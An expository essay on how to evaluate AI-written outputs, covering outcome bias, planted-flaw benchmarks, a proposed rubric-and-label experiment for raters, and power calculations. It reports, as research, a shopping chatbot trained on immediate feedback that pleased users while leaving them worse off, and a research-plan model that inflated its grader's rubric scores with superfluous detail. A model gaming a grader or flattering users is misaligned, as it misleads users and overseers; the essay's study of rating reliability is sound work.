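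Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the products and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to keep or return the product.

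| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after simulated results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First satisfaction rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second satisfaction rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings didn't show which chatbot was better, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. In the second ratings, the better chatbot led by more than a point. This is good evidence that people can miss bad advice until they see its consequences. An AI model supplied all the training feedback, so the results don't show that feedback from people who had seen simulated results would train a better chatbot.

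Results are also unusually easy to interpret in shopping. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and luck doesn't affect whether the chatbot told the truth about it. Results are harder to interpret for research plans and medical advice, because good advice can turn out badly through bad luck.

### Good decisions with bad results

People who know a result tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment by Fischhoff, people who had learned how a situation turned out estimated how likely that outcome would seem to people who didn't know. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities those people actually gave.

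Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows. It can occur without hindsight bias if the judge knows exactly how likely each result was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for this by telling 20 students the odds and having them rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

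In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that caused him pain and kept him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician chose to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. In both versions, the operation offered him roughly 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, compared with 10 without it.

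Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher when they turned out well. One pair, about a test for a foot infection, showed no difference. The students rated both versions of every case, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. Good results raised ratings by 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, depending on whether the physician or the patient made the decision. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08) among people who said that results shouldn't count, so telling raters to ignore a result may not be enough. One reason, Baron and Hershey suggest, is that a result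 draws attention to the arguments that fit it. After a death, for example, the 8% risk looks like a more important objection.

The same thing could happen to plan A, the sound plan for testing the tutoring scheme. Suppose tutoring raises reading scores by 0.4 standard deviations and the trial has 100 pupils in each group. Because pupils' scores vary, the trial has about a 20% chance of finding no significant benefit. If that happens, a rater who had given plan A a 7 might lower it to a 4. But the design is as good as it was before, and anyone who understood it already knew about this risk.

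Plan B would seldom lose points this way. Suppose regression to the mean adds 0.3 standard deviations to the apparent benefit, and the group sizes and noise are the same. Plan B would then show a significant benefit more than 99% of the time, and more than half the time even if the tutoring did nothing. A rater who judged plans by their results would learn to prefer plan B.

Results can still be fair evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may suggest that the decision-maker knew of a danger the judge doesn't know about, and that people can use results to learn the odds for similar decisions later. Their students couldn't justify using the result this way, because they knew everything relevant that the physician knew. But if raters of hard-to-assess outputs can't tell from reading a plan whether it is sound, its result may be the best evidence they have.

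Suppose a rater thinks a plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that 80% of sound plans and 40% of unsound ones produce a good result. A bad result should lower her confidence that the plan is sound from 50% to 25%. If careful reading had already made her 95% sure, it should lower her confidence only to 86%. This reasoning depends on unsound plans failing more often than sound ones, so it doesn't apply to flaws like plan B's, which make good results more likely.

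Outcome bias may account for some of the drop that Si and colleagues found. Whether an idea is new doesn't depend on whether it works, but the AI ideas' novelty scores fell by about a point once reviewers could see the results. Disappointing results may have made the ideas seem less original. But the later reviewers also read full papers, where overlap with earlier work may be easier to spot than in a proposal. Changes in an idea's novelty score correlated with changes in its effectiveness score (0.43), which fits both explanations. Researchers could distinguish between them by giving some reviewers the papers without the results and comparing the two groups' novelty scores.

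## How to test a rating design

None of the experiments on human raters described so far varied the criteria, the label and the true quality of AI outputs together. An experiment that did could show whether a rubric keeps a label from biasing raters, and whether it also helps them recognise the better output. A research team could run one with AI-written research plans as follows.

### The eight conditions

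The team varies three things at once, which makes this a 2 × 2 × 2 factorial design:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | A rubric, then an overall score from 0 to 10 | The overall score only |
| Label | "An earlier reviewer recommended this plan" | "An earlier reviewer advised against this plan" |
| Timing | Label before the plan | Label after a first score |

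Every rater gives the same kind of overall score, so a difference between the groups can't come from the number of points on the scale, as it could in Quinn's comparison of two grading scales. The labels contain no numbers because a number might also act as an anchor.

A computer randomly assigns each rater to rubric or no rubric and to one of the two timings. Raters keep both assignments throughout, because they can't forget a rubric they have read, but the label changes from plan to plan. Each rater scores eight plans from a pool of 32. Four of the eight are sound, and four contain a planted difference, here a flaw that the team has added. Half of the plans of each kind have the favourable label. The pool includes a sound and a flawed version of every plan, but no rater sees both versions of the same plan, because comparing them would reveal the flaw.

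The labels can be true if the team collects two real reviews of each version and keeps only the versions on which the reviewers disagreed. A label about authorship would be riskier because raters might not believe it. The physicists who reviewed research plans for Liu and colleagues recognised most of the AI-written ones, so many would presumably have doubted a "human-written" label.

### Where the right answer comes from

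The team can measure detection only if it knows which version is better, and the most direct way to know is to plant a flaw in one. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took experiments from well-reviewed machine-learning papers, had AI models turn each into a proposal of about 1,050 words, and then changed one methodological choice. The typical edit altered 2% of the text, so the two versions hardly differed in length or polish. AI models also checked that each edit would change the experiment, that a reader could find the flaw without the original paper, and that odd wording didn't give it away.

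A planted flaw may turn out not to be a flaw. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 of the pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the whole set is valid. In most of the rejected pairs, reviewers considered the new method a reasonable alternative or a problem only under unstated assumptions. If the other 14% of pairs contain no real difference in quality, even a perfect rater would match the answer key only about 93% of the time. Picking the hardest pairs makes this worse. Among reviewed pairs that three leading AI models all got wrong, only 66% were valid. One person checked each pair, so a team that depends on a few dozen plans should have several experts check every flaw.

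Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems, which together caught 93. In all seven they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Nobody knows how closely Litvak's mix of errors resembles the mix in real papers. Human raters may miss different things, but the team should include some plans that leave out something important, such as what happens to pupils who drop out.

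A rating experiment needs sound versions of the plans as well as flawed ones, because it has to show that the sound ones score higher. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted 36 errors into one AI-written paper and gave everyone an hour to find problems in it. Every group had the same errors to find, but a reviewer who objected to everything could do well.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest completed research as another standard, because somebody already knows the answer. But a rater may have read the published study, and a plan that departs from its method isn't necessarily worse. *Idea2Plan* (2025) gives the example of testing a new jailbreak attack, a way of getting an AI system to break its rules. Researchers could choose different datasets or make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows about the system, and all of their plans could be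 sound.

The team could also carry out the plans, but this is expensive, and the results can mislead, as they would for plan B. For some plans, simulation avoids both problems. The team can generate test scores for a thousand imaginary trials in which tutoring has no effect, and count how often each plan would show a benefit. Plan B would show one much more often than plan A. The simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about how pupils' scores vary.

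Finally, independent experts can decide which plan is better, though they may disagree or all miss the same flaw. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), 25 machine-learning experts compared research plans from two versions of an AI model, one of which had received extra training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, at 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the plan from the version with extra training 70% of the time.

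This is good evidence about the two models, but the experts' votes provide surprisingly little information about particular goals. All three experts preferred the same plan for only 33 goals, 31 of them in favour of the trained model. If each expert had picked the trained model's plan with a probability of 70%, whatever the goal, they would be expected to agree on about 37. Ties may explain part of the shortfall. Still, a vote among three such experts would be an unreliable way to decide which plan in a single pair is better.

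### When the rubric contains the answer

If the team defines true quality as the number of rubric items that a plan meets, raters with the rubric will appear to detect quality better, even if the items are pointless. For example, if the rubric awards a point for naming a start date, raters who have it will reward start dates and the other raters won't. The team will then count this difference as better detection, when it only results from how they defined quality.

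Goel and colleagues' work shows that one AI rater's rubric scores can drift from another AI rater's judgements. They trained a model to write research plans, using a copy of the original model to grade the plans against rubrics that another AI model had extracted from published papers. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps a stronger AI grader's scores stopped rising, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail. The researchers stopped at an earlier version and relied on the human experts' final comparison, rather than the training scores, to judge whether training had worked.

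Even when a rubric doesn't define quality, it can also give the answer away. Ebadian and colleagues gave AI raters increasingly specific hints on a set of hard pairs of proposals. Telling the raters that one proposal in the pair contained a flaw raised their accuracy, and naming the category of flaw brought the largest further gain. For plan B, the criterion "Did the tutored pupils start with lower scores than the others?" would be an even bigger hint. If raters found the flaw after reading it, the team would learn only that people can follow instructions.

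To prevent this, one person can write a single rubric for all 32 plans without seeing any flaws, and another can plant the flaws without seeing the rubric. Ebadian and colleagues sorted their flaws into eight categories, including unfair comparisons, circular evaluation and measures that don't match the claim. A rubric that covered all eight for every plan would still suggest where to look without revealing which flaw was present.

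Some of the flaws should fall outside the rubric, and the team should report detection rates for these separately. If raters who use the rubric find more of the flaws it covers but fewer of the others, the rubric may only have redirected their attention.

### What to measure

The experiment has four main outcomes:

| Outcome | How the team calculates it |
| --- | --- |
| Detection | Average score of sound versions minus average score of flawed versions |
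| Framing effect | Average score with the favourable label minus average score with the unfavourable one |
| Revision after the label | Revised score minus first score, among raters who see the label late |
| Time and cost | Minutes and pay for each plan |

Dividing the first three by the standard deviation of individual scores makes them comparable with results from other scales and with the earlier model of rating errors.

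Raters who see the label late begin by scoring each plan without it. These first scores are a baseline for telling whether the favourable label raises scores, the unfavourable one lowers them, or both.

A rater can mark down a flawed plan for an irrelevant reason, such as a dull title. The team should ask for a one-sentence explanation with each score and have someone who doesn't know the rater's condition check whether it mentions the planted flaw. Ebadian and colleagues ran a similar check on AI raters that picked the sound proposal in only one of its two positions. The raters' explanations for the correct choices identified the flaw in 76% of cases for the weaker model, Haiku 4.5, and 92% for Opus 4.6, so most of these choices weren't lucky guesses.

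A rubric that helps raters detect differences can still be inefficient if it slows them down. Suppose a rubric increases the detection gap from 0.5 to 0.6 but doubles the time per plan from 10 to 20 minutes. The number of raters needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the rubric reduces it by 31%. But each rater takes twice as long, so the total time rises by 39%. If the raters' errors are independent, it would be cheaper to drop the rubric and hire more people.

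### One regression for the final scores

The team can estimate most of these effects together:

score = β₀ + β₁R + β₂L + β₃RL + β₄Q + β₅RQ + β₆T + β₇TL + u + v + e

Here R is 1 for raters with the rubric and 0 for the rest. L is +½ for a favourable label and −½ for an unfavourable one, Q is +½ for a sound version and −½ for a flawed one, and T is +½ if the label comes first and −½ if it comes after a first score. The terms have these meanings:

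| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| β₀ | The average score without a rubric |
| β₁ | How much the rubric raises or lowers scores in general |
| β₂ | The framing effect without a rubric |
| β₃ | How much the rubric changes the framing effect |
| β₄ | Detection without a rubric |
| β₅ | How much the rubric changes detection |
| β₆ | How much seeing the label first raises or lowers scores in general |
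| β₇ | How much larger the framing effect is when the label comes first |
| u | How generous this rater is |
| v | How appealing this plan is in either version |
| e | Everything else that affects this one score |

The rubric-by-label term, β₃, shows whether the rubric reduces the label's effect on scores. If β₂ is 0.4 and β₃ is −0.4, the label changes scores by 0.4 without the rubric and has no effect with it.

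Interaction terms are easy to misread. A reader's comment on the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a study of leadership and learning from accidents in hospitals. The coefficients were roughly +1 for leadership and −1 for the interaction between leadership and large size, so leadership had an effect in small hospitals and none in large ones. But the researchers concluded that leadership mattered in general, and more so in small hospitals.

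The terms u and v are random effects, which treat the raters and plans as samples from larger populations. Without them, the regression would treat eight scores from one strict rater as scores from eight different people. The team should also let the framing effect and detection vary by rater, and let detection vary by plan too, because some flaws are easier to see than others.

This last kind of variation is why the design has 32 plans. Suppose the detection gap varies between plans with a standard deviation of 0.3. With eight plans, the standard error of the average gap would be at least 0.3/√8, or about 0.11, however many people rated them. With 32 plans, the minimum is about 0.05.

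### How many raters

The calculation is simplest if each person rates one plan and effects are measured in standard deviations of the scores. An effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level.

Suppose the team tests only the label, without a rubric, and divides N people equally between the favourable and unfavourable versions. Each average has a variance of 2/N. The difference between the averages has a variance of 4/N, the sum of the two, so its standard error is 2/√N. To detect a framing effect of 0.4, the team needs (2 × 2.8 / 0.4)² = 196 people.

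Testing whether a rubric removes this effect means comparing two framing effects, each of which is already a difference. The N people now fall into four cells, so each average has a variance of 4/N. All four variances add, and the standard error becomes 4/√N. The change to detect is still 0.4, from 0.4 without the rubric to 0 with it, so the team needs four times as many people. If the rubric only halves the framing effect, the change is 0.2, and detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people again:

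| What the team wants to show | Change to detect | People, one rating each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label affects scores without a rubric | 0.4 | 196 |
| The rubric removes the framing effect | 0.4 | 784 |
| The rubric halves the framing effect | 0.2 | 3,136 |

If a rubric removed the framing effect, a study of 196 people with the rubric and 196 without it would have only a 51% chance of showing this. If the rubric halved the effect, the chance would be 17%. As with Quinn's two gaps, checking whether the effect is significant in each group is no substitute for testing the difference between the groups. Even if the rubric did nothing, each group would have an 80% chance of showing a significant effect, so there would be a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of a significant effect without the rubric and a non-significant one with it.

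A small experiment that finds a significant interaction will probably exaggerate its size. *You need 16 times the sample size* gives the example of an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect and a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When the interaction is significant, its estimate averages more than three times the true value.

The number of people needed depends on how the rubric changes the framing effect, as *In Search of the Lost Interaction* stresses for interactions in general. If raters with the rubric reacted against the label, so that the effect went from 0.4 to −0.4, 196 people would be enough. A partial reduction is much harder to detect. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, detecting a 70% reduction in an effect takes twice as many people as detecting its disappearance.

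A small interaction may also come from the scale. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* cites a warning by Garcia-Marques and colleagues that researchers can't interpret an interaction smaller than both main effects, because it may only reflect how impressions turn into scores. If the rubric makes raters so strict that most plans get a 1 or a 2, an unfavourable label can hardly lower the scores further, so the framing effect shrinks even if raters trust the label just as much.

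The figure of 784 people also depends on the change averaging 0.4 across both timings. If the label matters only when it comes first, as in the beer and wine experiments, the team needs 784 people in that half, or 1,568 overall. Showing that the rubric's protection differs by 0.4 between the two timings would take 3,136 people. The regression above therefore leaves out a term for all three factors together, and the team should treat any such difference as exploratory.

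Testing whether the rubric helps raters detect flawed plans also means testing an interaction. If the rubric raises the gap between ratings of sound and flawed plans from 0.3 to 0.7, the study again needs 784 people to test for that change of 0.4.

### What repeated ratings change

Having each person rate eight plans reduces these numbers a great deal. A strict rater is strict under both labels, so the strictness cancels out when the team compares her scores for plans with favourable labels and plans with unfavourable ones. Suppose that raters' general strictness accounts for a share ρ of the variance in scores, that each rater scores m plans, and that the label's effect varies between raters with a standard deviation of ω. The variance of one rater's own framing effect is then about

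4(1 − ρ)/m + ω²

With ρ = 0.3, m = 8 and ω = 0.3, this comes to 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.44. The team would need about 22 raters to detect the framing effect without a rubric, 87 to show that the rubric removes the effect and 345 to show that the rubric halves it.

Having each person rate more plans reduces only the first part of the variance. Even if each person could rate an unlimited number of plans, the last test would still require about 71 raters, because people differ in how much the label sways them. Fatigue also limits how many plans each person can rate. At 15 minutes a plan, 87 raters would take a total of 174 hours, and 345 would take 690.

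All of these numbers depend on guesses about how much scores vary, and those guesses can be badly wrong. In the peer-review trial with the frozen figure, Liu and colleagues based their estimate on conference scores with an average variance of 1.53, but their own three sets of scores had variances between 2.00 and 2.69. They suggest their scores varied more because the conference reviewers had already seen the authors' replies and perhaps each other's opinions, and because their own participants came from more varied fields. A pilot with the actual plans and similar raters would give a better estimate.

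### Keeping the comparison fair

Raters who know that the experiment is about labels may try to ignore them. Liu and colleagues told participants that the study was about new types of media in papers, such as animations. Afterwards they asked whether participants had suspected deception, and planned to exclude anyone who had worked out the real purpose, but nobody had. The team could truthfully say that it wants to know how people judge research plans, and explain the labels afterwards. Hiding the purpose is harder here because the label keeps changing, so the team should also separately analyse the rating each person gives to their first plan, before they can see a pattern.

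All raters should have the same information when they give their final scores, as in the corrected-figure trial. Here, raters who see the label late get a second look at the plan, so those who see it early should also have a chance to reconsider.

Deciding what raters without the rubric should read is harder. If they read nothing, the rubric's advantage may come from facts about research methods that any short text could have taught. If they read the same facts in ordinary paragraphs, the experiment tests only whether a list of criteria is a better format. A developer deciding whether to use a rubric at all would want the comparison with raters who read nothing.

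Before collecting data, the team should publish its main outcomes, the regression, the number of raters and the rules for excluding anyone. Otherwise it could keep dividing the raters by age, field or confidence until the rubric seemed to work for some group. Data Colada suspects that many published interaction effects arose this way. Even careful researchers depart from their plans. Liu and colleagues registered a comparison of average overall scores, but later switched to a test based on the order of the scores and added the evaluation score. They gave sensible reasons for both changes, but a team can consider most questions about tests and outcomes beforehand.

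The plans should be hard but not impossible for the raters to judge. The team could have specialists check the flaws and people from neighbouring fields rate the plans. If raters in a pilot catch nearly every flaw, or none, the rubric can make little difference. Catching none is a real risk when people score plans one at a time. Ebadian and colleagues found that every AI rater was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it scored proposals separately than when it compared the two versions.

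### A factorial experiment on AI raters

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of this kind on three AI models, Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, which return a choice or a score without a written explanation. The researchers collected 702,000 judgements of jokes, answers to requests and summaries, changing how the texts were presented but not their content.

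In most comparisons, option A comes first and option B second, so a preference for A could be a preference for either the letter or the position. Agrawal and Mamidi varied letter and position separately in a 2 × 2 design. Putting a summary first lowered Jev's probability of choosing it by 6.1 percentage points, while the letter made almost no difference. For Clef Flash, position had no effect, but labeling a summary B raised its probability of being chosen by 8.2 points.

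To test labels, the researchers told the models that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, then swapped the figures. The swap changed Perplexity Decider's choice for 40.4% of joke pairs. Repeating an identical request altered the choice in only 0.08% of cases, so random variation can't explain the result. The researchers also tested labels with the value "not provided". Adding this empty source label to both summaries lowered Jev's probability for the first one by 4.7 points. A researcher who compared labelled texts only with unlabelled ones would have mistaken this for an effect of what the label said.

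Changing the rating scale affected the scores more than their order. With seven levels instead of four, Jev's ratings of humour fell by 7.6% of the scale's range. Across all the scale changes, its new scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with the old ones. But the descriptions of the levels changed along with their number, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The team can borrow the swapped labels, the neutral control and the repeated requests, but it can't use the results to predict what people will do. Agrawal and Mamidi took their human judgements from existing datasets, and the people who made them never saw the experimental labels. The models could also judge each pair under 28 conditions without remembering it, whereas a person would soon recognise the text. The 702,000 judgements give precise estimates for these three models, but three is a small sample of raters,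 and the models often disagreed. Perplexity Decider favoured the first position for jokes but the second for answers to requests.
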